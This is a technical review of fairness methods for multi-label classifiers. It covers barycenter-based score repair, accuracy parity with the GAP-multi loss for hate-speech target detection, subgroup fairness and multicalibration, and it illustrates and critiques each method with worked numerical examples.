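In practice, a developer has only a sample of scores from each group. Computing the exact barycenter of several samples is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Li and colleagues use an approximation instead:

1. For each pair of groups, they compute the optimal transport map between the two samples. Four groups require six maps.
2. For each person, they find the matching scores in every other group and average them with the person's own scores, weighting each group by its size.
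3. They take all these averages together as the approximate barycenter.
4. They compute one more map for each group, from its sample to this approximate barycenter.

In the admissions example, this gives the exact barycenter. If the groups have different sample sizes, one person's scores may map to several possible values, and the method picks one at random.

The approximation comes from Johannes von Lindheim's *Simple Approximative Algorithms for Free-Support Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022), and its objective value is at most twice that of the exact barycenter. Using an approximate target may change scores more than necessary, but the groups end up just as equal because they all still move to the same distribution.

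The factor of two is a weak guarantee, though. Von Lindheim shows that pooling the groups' distributions also meets it, without any computation, and calls the pooled result "rather useless". For example, if everyone in group A scores 0 and everyone in group B scores 1, the barycenter gives everyone 0.5. The pooled distribution gives a random half of each group 0 and the other half 1, which makes the average squared change in score exactly twice as large. The argument for the approximation therefore has to rely on how it performs in practice.

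The maps cover only people in the sample. For anyone else, Li and colleagues use kernel regression, which averages the destinations of sampled people in the same group and gives more weight to those with similar scores. Suppose a new applicant in group B scores (0.5, 0.7). With weights of exp(−d²/h²), where d is the distance to a sampled applicant and h = 0.2, the applicant at (0.4, 0.8) gets 88% of the weight and the one at (0.6, 0.4) gets 12%. The new applicant's adjusted scores are about (0.5, 0.75).

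The parameter h controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. A large h pulls everyone towards the group's average, while a small h matches each person to the nearest sampled person. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the unfairness that remains for new inputs. One term of the bound vanishes as h approaches zero, but the other is proportional to the sampling error divided by h⁴. At h = 0.02, the smallest value in their experiments, 1/h⁴ is 6.25 million, so the bound offers little practical assurance.

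Sampling error also becomes harder to reduce as the number of labels grows. Li and colleagues cite a result for T > 4 outputs, which implies that the sample size needed to keep the squared Wasserstein error below η is roughly proportional to η^(−T/2). For η = 0.1, going from five labels to ten multiplies the required sample by about 300 if the constants stay the same. Real scores may be easier to estimate, because scores for related labels tend to rise and fall together.

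Better barycenter algorithms may not remove the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several algorithms on a related task, repairing the input data before training a classifier. Most improved fairness, but those that worked directly on the samples tended to lose accuracy, while those based on neural networks tended to preserve accuracy but left some unfairness.

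### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

Li and colleagues tested the repair on ten attributes in CelebA, such as smiling and wearing a hat, and on five diseases in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They divided people into four groups by gender and age. Because optimal transport is slow on large samples, they computed the repair from only 5% of the training images, about 8,100 faces and 11,200 X-rays.

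They compared it with four other methods:

- the separate repair of each score by Hu, Ratz and Charpentier
- adversarial debiasing, which adjusts the scores so that a second network can't guess the group from them
- SimFair's penalty on average scores, used to retrain the model's last layer
- the FRAPPÉ correction with the same penalty.

At the same accuracy, the joint repair left much less unfairness than SimFair, adversarial debiasing or FRAPPÉ. Those three methods could reach low unfairness only with a substantial loss of accuracy. FRAPPÉ and SimFair performed about equally well, which fits the finding by Ţifrea and colleagues that a correction can match full training.

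Li and colleagues show these results as curves, without exact figures. The unfairness scale runs to about 0.4 for CelebA but only 0.014 for CheXpert. This number is also the smallest mean squared change that would give exact parity. If that change is spread evenly over the labels, 0.4 means moving each of CelebA's ten scores by about 0.2, while 0.014 means moving each of CheXpert's five scores by about 0.05. The negligible loss of accuracy on CheXpert is therefore less impressive, because there was much less unfairness to repair.

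The comparison measures unfairness by the distance to the barycenter, which favours the joint repair because the repair reduces that distance. The other methods are meant to equalise average scores, equalise the distribution of each score, or produce scores that don't reveal a person's group. The experiments with several labels don't report gaps in actual decisions, such as the share of people with at least one positive prediction.

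A multi-class experiment is more convincing on this point. It used data on about 8,000 customers, divided into four groups by gender and marital status, and measured demographic parity of the predicted class. The joint repair balanced accuracy and fairness better than a method designed specifically for demographic parity.

Another experiment shows that separate repairs can fail on real data. Li and colleagues repaired the internal representations of two image models, which describe each face by 128 or 512 numbers instead of a few labels. Equalising each number separately across groups did not improve distributional parity, and the groups remained clearly distinguishable. The joint repair reduced the differences but somewhat lowered accuracy on later tasks.

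### Knowing the group, and knowing the truth

The repair uses a different map for each group, so each prediction requires knowing the person's group. MinDiff needs this information only during training. A forum could detect which religion a comment mentions, but many lenders and employers don't know an applicant's ethnicity. The groups also can't overlap, so a comment that mentions two religions would need a group of its own.

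Taturyan, Chzhen and Hebiri avoid this requirement for a single numerical prediction by using a model that predicts group membership (*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*). If this approach were extended to several labels, errors in predicting the group would add to the errors in estimating the maps.

A more basic problem is that equal distributions may be the wrong goal when the true rates differ. Suppose a perfect X-ray model gives every patient with a disease a score of 1 and everyone else 0. If 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients are ill, and the groups are equally large, the barycenter gives 60% of each group a score of 0, 30% a score of 0.5 and 10% a score of 1. Three quarters of the ill older patients would drop from 1 to 0.5, and a third of the healthy younger patients would rise from 0 to 0.5. A doctor who followed up every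 score of 0.5 or more would examine those healthy patients unnecessarily, and one who used a higher threshold would miss those ill older patients.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that distributional parity is a strong requirement and can reduce accuracy more than a weaker one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on why the recorded rates differ between groups. If the labels are biased, equalising the scores may correct the difference, but if one group really is ill more often, equalising them makes the model worse for people who need treatment.

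Conditioning on the true labels would avoid this problem. Li and colleagues suggest a version for equalized odds that splits the training data by true class and computes a separate repair for each. A similar version for equal opportunity repairs only one class. For a forum, this would mean equalising the scores of harmless comments and leaving the others unchanged.

But nobody knows the true class of a new comment, so the method uses the class that the original model predicts. This substitution fails when the model wrongly predicts that a harmless comment is toxic, which is the kind of error that matters most to the forum. The equalized-odds version then applies the repair for toxic comments. The comment's new scores resemble those of a toxic comment, so the forum will probably still hide it. The equal-opportunity version would leave the comment's scores unchanged, because it repairs only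 comments that the model predicts to be harmless. In a group with more false positives, more harmless comments would therefore get the wrong repair or none. Li and colleagues report no experiments with these versions.

### Is fair composition a special case?

Dwork and Ilvento raised the problem that fair components can combine unfairly. Li and colleagues describe this as a special case of multi-output fairness and say their repair can solve it directly. This is largely right for demographic parity between groups.

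In Dwork and Ilvento's college example, fewer students in group A than in group B got a place after two applications, because some students in group A had a chance of 1 at each college and others 0.5, while everyone in group B had a chance of 0.75. If the groups are equally large, the repair gives half of each group a chance of 0.625 and the other half 0.875, and 92.2% of each group then gets at least one place. The repair has to divide group B's identical students at random to do this.

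Even for groups, the claim holds only if someone collects all the scores and adjusts them together, which separate colleges or advertisers might refuse to allow. The final rule also has to depend only on the scores. In Dwork and Ilvento's advertising model, the rule that chooses between two bids can depend on who the user is, so equal distributions of bids don't guarantee equal chances of seeing an ad.

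The repair also doesn't cover decisions in which candidates affect one another. Dwork and Ilvento consider an employer who interviews people in order and stops once the posts are filled. People with friends at the company tend to hear about the job sooner. If one group has more such friends, it can get more of the jobs even when both groups have the same score distribution. Dwork and Ilvento propose considering the candidates in a random order.

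The claim is false for individual fairness, which is the subject of most of their paper. The violation in their Theorem 2 involves only two people, who can both belong to the same group. If everyone belongs to the same group, distributional parity holds automatically and the repair changes nothing, so the violation remains.

The repair can even create a violation. Suppose two groups are the same size, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 in group A and from 0.2 to 1 in group B. The repair raises every score in group A by 0.1 and lowers every score in group B by 0.1. Two equally qualified people, one from each group, who both scored 0.5 now score 0.6 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts only the one in group A.

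## When the labels are themselves groups

A forum that compares error rates for comments about different groups first has to know which groups each comment is about. Target-group detection identifies them automatically. It is multi-label prediction in which the labels are the groups. For example, one label shows whether a comment is about Black people, and another shows whether it is about Asian people. A comment can be about a group without being hostile to it.

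### Why one target per post is too few

*Fairly Accurate* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2025) gives the example of a post arguing that hiring in Western countries puts women and non-white people at a disadvantage. Six of the seven racial labels in the paper's data apply to this post, all except "white". A classifier that outputs only one target can identify at most one of the six.

Data that record only one target per post also distort training and testing. If a dataset lists only "Black" for this post, a classifier that correctly adds "Asian" is scored as making a false positive. Some older datasets allow only one label per post. One from 2016 sorts posts into racist, sexist and normal, so an insult aimed at Black women can be labeled racist or sexist but not both.

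Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had already let annotators mark several targets for each post, and Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, had trained multi-label classifiers to predict targets. Gupta and colleagues add a fairness requirement across the labels.

### Accuracy parity

The requirement is accuracy parity. The accuracy for group i is the share of posts for which the classifier correctly decides whether the post is about that group, and it has to be the same for all groups:

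P(Ŷᵢ = Yᵢ) = P(Ŷⱼ = Yⱼ) for every pair of groups i and j.

Here each group has its own component classifier, and all of these classifiers classify the same posts. The comparisons for the comment forum instead apply the same classifier to comments about different groups.

Accuracy weights a missed target and a false alarm equally. Gupta and colleagues argue that equal weighting suits target detection, unlike lending, where refusing a good borrower and accepting a bad one have different costs. They say that mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse.

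That argument works for swaps, because each swap is a miss for one group and a false alarm for the other. But a multi-label classifier can also miss a group without wrongly predicting another, or predict an extra group. Whether those errors are equally bad depends on how people use the labels. Gupta and colleagues also mention advertising medicines to patients with different diseases, where a patient who never sees the right advert seems worse off than one who sees an extra advert. Groups with equal accuracy can also have opposite kinds of error, as in the triage example from Grazioso and colleagues.

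### The conflict with equalized odds

Gupta and colleagues reject equalized odds for this task, partly because they believe it is incompatible with accuracy parity. The reason lies in the base rate, the share of posts that are about a group. With TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate),

accuracy = TPR × base rate + TNR × (1 − base rate).

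If two groups have the same TPR and TNR, as equalized odds requires, their accuracies differ by

(base rateᵢ − base rateⱼ) × (TPR − TNR).

The paper's made-up example has 200 posts, of which 100 are about group A and 20 about group B.

| | TPR | False positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, group A | 80% | 30% | 20 | 30 | 75% |
| Equalized odds, group B | 80% | 30% | 4 | 54 | 71% |
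| Accuracy parity, group A | 77% | 23% | 23 | 23 | 77% |
| Accuracy parity, group B | 75% | 23% | 5 | 41 | 77% |

If a classifier satisfies equalized odds with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 70% in both groups, and the groups' base rates are 50% and 10%, then their accuracies differ by (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that both criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts at random. The formula shows that the second exception is wrong, because the gap also disappears when TPR equals TNR, whether or not the model predicts at random. A classifier with a TPR and TNR of 90% for every group satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates, and so does a perfect classifier.

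In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) had already derived this condition for ordinary groups of people. They also trained a classifier that came close to meeting both criteria on census data. It almost eliminated an accuracy gap of about 12 points that the other methods left, but it made more errors overall.

The two criteria are nearly compatible in this example. In the bottom two rows, the rates for A and B differ by at most two points, and a classifier with a TPR and TNR of 77% for both groups would satisfy both criteria. The example also compares a worse classifier with a better one, with total errors falling from 108 to 92, so the improvement for group B doesn't come from the choice of criterion alone.

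Gupta and colleagues are right that false alarms can outnumber correct flags for a rarely mentioned group. Under equalized odds, only 16 of the 70 posts flagged as being about group B are about it (23%), and a toxicity model trained on those posts would learn little about abuse of that group. But accuracy parity raises the share only to 15 of 56 (27%).

### The GAP-multi loss

Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) developed a training penalty for accuracy parity between two groups and tested it on hate speech detection for speakers of different English dialects. Gupta and colleagues extend it to any number of labels. Their loss, GAP-multi, is

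loss = Σᵢ Eᵢ + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)².

Eᵢ is the cross-entropy for label i, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The second sum covers every pair of groups, so it has 21 terms when there are seven groups.

Cross-entropy can be used in training because, unlike accuracy, it changes smoothly. But it is an average over posts, so groups with equal cross-entropy can still have different accuracies, just as equal average scores in SimFair can still lead to unequal decisions.

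The loss also weights the posts so that those about a group count as much in total as those that aren't. It therefore targets balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR)/2,

which is also the main measure in the experiments. There is a good reason for this choice. If 2% of posts are about Native Americans, a model that never predicts that label is 98% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

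However, the change undermines both arguments for accuracy parity. The base rate no longer appears in the formula, so equalized odds now guarantees parity instead of conflicting with it. In the table, the equalized-odds classifier has a balanced accuracy of 75% for both groups, while the accuracy-parity classifier has 77% for A and 76% for B. The two error types also no longer count equally. For group B, a miss lowers balanced accuracy by 1/40 and a false alarm by 1/360, so one miss counts as much as nine false alarms.

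### Comparing pairs or comparing with the mean

Gupta and colleagues considered penalising each group's distance from the average error. They chose to compare pairs of groups instead because, they argue, comparing groups with the average can hide differences between them, for example when two minority groups have very different errors that average out to the majority's.

With squared penalties, this can't happen. If G is the number of groups and Ē is their average error, then

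Σᵢ<ⱼ (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)² = G Σᵢ Eᵢ² − (Σᵢ Eᵢ)² = G Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Ē)².

The first step expands the squares, and the second uses Σᵢ Eᵢ = GĒ. If two minority groups have errors of 0.1 and 0.3 and a majority has 0.2, the squared pairwise differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.06. The squared distances from the mean sum to 0.02, and three times that is also 0.06. The two penalties therefore differ only by a constant factor, and a developer can switch from the pairwise penalty to the mean-based one by multiplying λ by G.

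The paper's own mean-based formula uses absolute distances, which behave differently in training. But these also add up to zero only when all the errors are equal, so they don't hide such differences either.

The other argument for pairs is speed. Gupta and colleagues say that computing the mean first would delay calculations that could otherwise run in parallel. But averaging seven numbers should take almost no time, and the mean version has seven terms instead of 21. With 30 groups, it would have 30 terms instead of 435.

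The identity also shows what the penalty does during training. A small change in Eᵢ changes the loss by that amount times

1 + 2λG(Eᵢ − Ē).

Labels with above-average errors therefore get more weight. With seven groups and λ = 0.4, the paper's tuned value, the weight is 1 + 5.6(Eᵢ − Ē). It becomes negative for any label whose error is more than about 0.18 below the average, and training then pushes that label's error up. Because the weight depends on G, a value of λ that works for seven groups may be too strong for thirty.

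### Results on two datasets

The main experiment used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Gupta and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained a few layers on top of it, with one output for each of seven racial groups. They compared GAP-multi with training on overall error alone and with CLA, a fairness penalty that they describe as balancing false negative rates. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

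| | No penalty | CLA | GAP-multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80.3 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Black | 86.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Latinx | 81.1 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| Native American | 65.0 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9 | 74.9 | 78.3 |
| White | 75.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| Average | 77.3 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Largest gap | 21.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |

GAP-multi reduced the largest gap by three quarters, mostly by improving the labels with the worst scores. The scores for Black and Middle Eastern people fell by 3.1 and 1.5 points, perhaps because the penalty gives little or negative weight to labels with low errors. GAP-multi lowered the share of all label predictions that were wrong from 7.65% to 6.85%, while CLA raised it to 12.10%. With a larger language model, RoBERTa, the gaps were 19.8 points without a penalty, 14.9 with CLA and 6.5 with GAP-multi.

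Gupta and colleagues also trained classifiers for two groups at a time, which let them include an adversarial method that only works for two. For Latinx and Middle Eastern people, the gap was 7.3 points without a penalty, 6.8 with the adversarial method, 2.8 with CLA and 0.6 with GAP-multi.

The scores may be too high for all methods. Gupta and colleagues describe the corpus as 135,556 posts, but Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 39,565 comments with 135,556 rows of annotations. After filtering, 44,816 entries remained, which is more than the number of comments, so some comments must appear more than once. If Gupta and colleagues split the data by row, the same comment could be in both the training and the test data. The ranking of the methods is probably less affected, since they all used the same data.

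HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and the experiment on it covered five groups: African, Arab, Asian, Caucasian and Hispanic. GAP-multi reduced the largest gap from 11.0 to 5.2 points with about the same average balanced accuracy, although CLA had the highest average, 74.8%. A stronger penalty steadily lowered accuracy on HateXplain, whereas fairness and accuracy improved together on Measuring Hate Speech. Gupta and colleagues suggest that group information helped training find a better solution on Measuring Hate Speech, but developers can't count on this, given the HateXplain results.

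### Posts about several groups at once

GAP-multi allows several targets per post, but it still reduces the errors to one figure per label. That figure doesn't distinguish errors on posts about one group from errors on posts about several.

Suppose 400 posts are about Black people only, 400 about Latinx people only and 200 about both. Two classifiers each miss the "Black" label on 60 posts and the "Latinx" label on 60 other posts, and neither produces any false positives.

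| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for each label | 95% | 95% |
| Posts about one group with an error | 120 of 800 (15%) | 0 of 800 |
| Posts about both groups with an error | 0 of 200 | 120 of 200 (60%) |

If both classifiers are equally confident in their correct answers and equally confident in their mistakes, they have the same total GAP-multi loss, and the penalty is zero. Yet Classifier 2 gets most posts about both groups wrong. If its 60 misses for each label fell on the same posts, the loss would still be the same. Classifier 2 would then get only 60 of those posts wrong, but it would find neither target in them.

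Gupta and colleagues don't report separate results for posts with several targets. Sachdeva and colleagues examined such posts in the same corpus, using eight broad categories such as race, gender and age. They selected comments in which the annotators or the classifier had identified two categories. Performance depended strongly on the pair, which scores for single labels don't reveal. It was generally worse for rare pairs, such as age and disability, and good for common ones, such as race and gender. But the classifier did best on some rare pairs of unrelated categories, such as age and sexual orientation, and did poorly on national origin and politics despite having more examples of that pair.

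This could matter for the rarest labels because of how people write about groups. Gupta and colleagues note that posts with six or seven racial targets often use broad terms such as "non-white". A classifier could learn to mark Native Americans and Pacific Islanders as targets whenever it sees such a term and still miss posts specifically about them. Reporting the true positive rate separately for posts with one target and posts with several would show whether this happens.

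A developer could also add an error term to the loss for posts with several targets, or for each common pair of groups, if there are enough examples. But some distinctions are missing from the labels. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a comment about a Black woman gets the same labels as one about a Black person and a woman. Measuring errors for Black women as a group would require annotators to record that difference.

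## Guarantees for many overlapping groups

Checking one attribute at a time can miss gaps between intersectional subgroups, as in the earlier example of a classifier that favours Black men and white women. Combining several labels makes these gaps harder to find, because the overall decision can have them even when none of the individual labels has them.

### Gaps that appear only at intersections

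Suppose the forum has 1,000 harmless comments about each of four groups, and each of its two classifiers wrongly flags 100 of the comments about each group.

| Harmless comments about | Flagged as toxic | Flagged as insulting | Flagged as both | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim women | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 (20%) |
| Muslim men | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 (10%) |
| Christian women | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 (10%) |
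| Christian men | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 (20%) |

Each classifier has a false positive rate of 10% in all four groups, so it passes a per-label check even at the intersections. The overall decision also passes if the auditor checks one attribute at a time, because the forum hides 15% of harmless comments about each of Muslims, Christians, women and men. The auditor can find the gap only by checking the overall decision at the intersections.

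### Weighting subgroups by size

Kearns and colleagues extend fairness to a large collection of subgroups by limiting each subgroup's gap multiplied by its size. For the forum's overall decision, their condition on false positives requires

P(about g, Y = 0) · |P(Ŷ = 1 | about g, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)| ≤ γ

for every subgroup g in the collection. As before, Y = 0 means that a comment is harmless on every label. The first factor is the share of all comments that are harmless and about g. The second is the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the forum's overall rate.

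If the 4,000 harmless comments in the table come from a total of 5,000, the first factor is 0.2 for Muslim women and the second is 0.05, so the product is 0.01. At the average rate, the forum would have hidden 150 of the harmless comments in this group. It hid 50 more, which is 1% of all 5,000 comments.

The product cannot exceed the subgroup's share of comments. With γ = 0.005, the forum would fail because of how it treats comments about Muslim women, but it could hide every harmless comment about a subgroup with only 25 such comments and still pass. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably estimate the rates of very small groups. The condition therefore protects large subgroups much better than small ones, which are often the ones people worry about most.

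An auditor can apply the condition directly to an OR rule, because it uses only the final decisions, the true labels and the protected attributes. Searching many subgroups for the worst violation is harder. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially the same problem as predicting the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If religion and gender help someone guess which harmless comments the forum hides, the guesses can be used to find a subgroup whose harmless comments are hidden at an unusual rate. No known algorithm solves this problem quickly in every case, even when the subgroups are simple combinations of attributes.

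Standard learning methods often work anyway. On data about communities and crime, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across all groups that a weighted score of 18 protected attributes could pick out. Their training method is a game in which an auditor repeatedly finds the worst-treated subgroup and a learner responds with a classifier that treats it better. The final system picks at random among the learner's classifiers. To use this method, a forum would need a learner that adjusts all its component classifiers together.

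### Counting the rates

Four yes-or-no attributes define 80 subgroups. Each attribute can be present, absent or left unspecified, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and one of these is the whole population. Eight of the subgroups specify one attribute, 24 specify two, 32 specify three and 16 specify all four. With three labels and one overall decision, an auditor has to estimate 80 × 4 = 320 rates. Ten attributes would give 59,048 subgroups and 236,192 rates.

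Each larger subgroup combines several of the 16 smallest ones, so if all 320 rates use the same harmless comments, 64 of them and the sizes of the 16 subgroups determine the rest. But those 64 are the hardest to estimate because they come from the smallest subgroups. If 10,000 harmless comments were spread evenly, each of the 16 subgroups would have 625, and an estimated false positive rate of 10% would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. For a subgroup with 25 comments, the standard error would be 6 points. Testing all 320 rates at the 5% level would produce about 16 false alarms even in a perfectly fair system.

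Having many subgroups is less of a problem for the size-weighted condition. Kearns and colleagues note that as the number of attributes increases, the number of subgroups grows exponentially, but the data needed for a given precision grow only linearly.

### Probabilities that are right within every group

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities are right on average. Among comments with a predicted 20% chance of being toxic, for example, about 20% should be toxic. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires this within every group in a chosen collection:

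|P(Y = 1 | about g, p = v) − v| ≤ α

for every group g and every predicted value v, apart from values that the model gives to very few members of the group. The groups can overlap and don't have to correspond to protected attributes.

Calibration for a few large groups is weak protection. A lender could give everyone in a group that group's average chance of repaying, which would be calibrated but would hurt the members most likely to repay. Multicalibration rules this out if the groups it covers include a subgroup that identifies those members. It can't help if the data contain nothing that distinguishes them, or if the recorded outcomes are biased.

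The training algorithm starts with any model and searches for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction. It corrects those predictions and repeats the search until no large error remains. Each correction moves the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process must end. Multicalibration therefore reduces accuracy very little, whereas equalising error rates often makes predictions less accurate.

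Multicalibration doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a ten-day forecast that puts the chance of rain each day at 80% in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Someone who expected rain whenever the chance was above 50% would be wrong about both dry days in the first city and none of the eight dry days in the second, for false positive rates of 100% and 0%.

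Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that such a difference need not be a sign of discrimination, because nobody could have told the dry days from the wet ones in advance. In moderation, however, accepting such a difference would mean hiding more harmless comments about a religion because other people write more abuse about it. A forum that wants equal opportunity therefore has to check its error rates as well.

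### Why calibrating each label is not enough

Suppose 10% of comments about each of two groups are toxic and 10% are insulting. In group A, the toxic comments are also the insulting ones, while in group B, no comment is both. The model predicts a 10% probability of each label for every comment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10% | 10% |
| Insulting | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 0% |
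| At least one label | 10% | 20% |
| Predicted chance of at least one, assuming independence | 19% | 19% |

Both predictions are exactly right in both groups, so the model is multicalibrated for each label. But the independence formula gives 1 − 0.9² = 19% for "any label", which is nearly twice the true figure in group A and slightly too low in group B. If the forum sent every comment with at least a 15% estimated chance of a violation to human reviewers, they would review all the comments about group A unnecessarily.

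Here the true labels coincide in one group but not in the other, whereas in the earlier examples of overlap it was the classifiers' mistakes that did. Neither label has any wrong predictions to correct. Adding more groups to the collection wouldn't help, because the labels would still be calibrated separately.

According to Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, the standard way to compute the probability of a whole label set is the independence formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the individual labels. With many labels, the result becomes too small to check. One of their datasets has 8,930 medical codes. A model that was 99.9% sure about each code would give its predicted label set a probability of about 0.013%.

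They also warn against checking calibration on all labels together. If a model predicts 20% for two labels whose true rates are 10% and 30%, the pooled average is right and the check misses both errors. Their own measure evaluates each label separately and gives positive and negative predictions equal weight. This solves the pooling problem, but a model could score perfectly on it and still be wrong about "any label", as in the table.

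The problem also arises without the independence formula. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) describe it for multi-class prediction, where an image can't be both a cat and a dog, so the chance of "cat or dog" is the sum of the two probabilities. The made-up numbers below, for four equally common kinds of image, show how the sum can be wrong even when both classes are calibrated.

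| Predicted cat, dog | True cat, dog | Predicted "cat or dog" | True "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 20%, 40% | 30%, 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 40%, 20% | 50%, 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 40%, 40% | 30%, 30% | 80% | 60% |

Among images with a predicted 20% chance of a cat, the share that actually show one is the average of 10% and 30%, which is 20%, as predicted. The other three averages also match their predictions. But among images with a predicted 40% chance of "cat or dog", only 20% show either.

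### Calibrating the combined event

The simplest remedy is to treat "any label" as a fourth label with its own prediction and make that prediction multicalibrated. In the two-group example, the model would have to predict 10% for group A and 20% for group B. This needs no theory beyond the yes-or-no case, and it is probably the best option for a forum with a fixed OR rule. However, if the forum later changed the rule, for example to hide only identity attacks and comments with at least two labels, it would need to calibrate a new prediction.

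A more general remedy is to predict a probability for each of the eight label sets and calibrate all eight together. Among comments that receive the same eight probabilities, each label set must occur as often as predicted. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, a 2021 paper by Zhao, Kim and colleagues, calls this distribution calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists joint, full, canonical and strong calibration as other names. If this condition holds within every group, the probabilities computed from these predictions are also calibrated in every group for any rule based on the true labels.

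An auditor would have to check every possible list of probabilities in every subgroup. Even with probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 19,448 possible lists for eight label sets. Gopalan and colleagues prove that even testing for this property can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Here the classes are label sets, and their number itself grows exponentially with the number of labels.

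Gopalan and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement called projected smooth calibration. For every set of classes, the sum of the predicted probabilities must be close to a calibrated prediction. If each possible set of labels is treated as a class, this covers every yes-or-no rule the forum could choose. For a fixed error level, the computation required is polynomial in the number of classes but exponential in the number of labels. It also rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks, and they show that under standard assumptions no algorithm can entirely avoid this increase.

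The OR rule is an easy special case. Every label set except the empty one satisfies it, so calibrating the probability of the empty set is enough.

### Calibrating for decisions

Zhao and colleagues reduce the cost by asking only whether predictions support particular decisions. Their requirement, decision calibration, compares the loss a decision-maker expects from the predictions with the loss that actually occurs:

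E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p))]

Here p is the predicted distribution, δ is the rule that turns it into an action, and ℓ is the loss from that action. Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the predicted distribution, and Y is the true outcome. The two sides must match for every loss in a chosen collection. If the number of possible actions is limited, as with "hide" and "leave up", the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of classes. But Gopalan and colleagues show that the computation is probably still intractable in the worst case.

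Decision calibration averages over the whole population, so it can hide differences between groups. If groups A and B are equally large, and the true rates of "any label" are 10% for A and 20% for B, a model that predicts 15% for every comment is right on average. A forum that left everything up would correctly expect 15% of its comments to be harmful, but that figure would be wrong for each group. Zhao and colleagues leave it to multicalibration to handle decision rules that use information beyond the predictions.

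Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, extend the idea to losses that aren't a weighted sum of the outcomes. The OR rule is an example, because for two labels

max(y₁, y₂) = y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂.

Separate predictions for y₁ and y₂ don't give the chance that both labels apply, which is the expected value of the product y₁y₂. Predicting the product as a third quantity makes the loss a weighted sum again, but T labels require 2ᵀ − 1 predicted quantities.

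Tang and colleagues prove that if decision-makers always take the action that looks best, the number of examples needed to check decision calibration grows at least with the square root of the number of quantities. If they instead respond gradually, choosing the better-looking action more often as its advantage grows, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of quantities. A forum with a fixed threshold doesn't respond gradually, so this second result doesn't apply to it. The second result also requires the total size of the weights in the loss to stay bounded, but the OR rule as written above has 2ᵀ − 1 weights of plus or minus one. Predicting "any label" directly avoids both problems.

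### Testing groups and label combinations together

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) offer a way to combine groups with label sets. They simulate outcomes from a model's predictions and ask whether any test in a chosen collection can distinguish the simulated outcomes from real ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove that passing all these tests is equivalent to multicalibration if the tests have access to the predictions.

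They note that the definition extends to other outcomes, though they develop it only for yes-or-no ones. For a forum, the simulation would draw a full set of labels for each comment. One test could count the comments that are about group A and have at least one label. If half of all comments are about group A, a model using the independence formula would produce such comments 9.5% of the time. The real rate is 5%, so the model would fail the test. The auditor chooses which groups and combinations matter, and the model has to be right only about those.

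*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, for a single yes-or-no outcome, multicalibration with error ε needs about 1/ε³ examples if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, multicalibration therefore needs a million examples and ordinary calibration 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

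With a fixed list of groups, the requirement stays at about 1/ε², because a model can predict the average outcome for each combination of memberships. The forum's four memberships give only 16 combinations. But such a model would give every comment about Black women the same score regardless of its text, so the forum's operators would instead want to correct a classifier that already uses the text.

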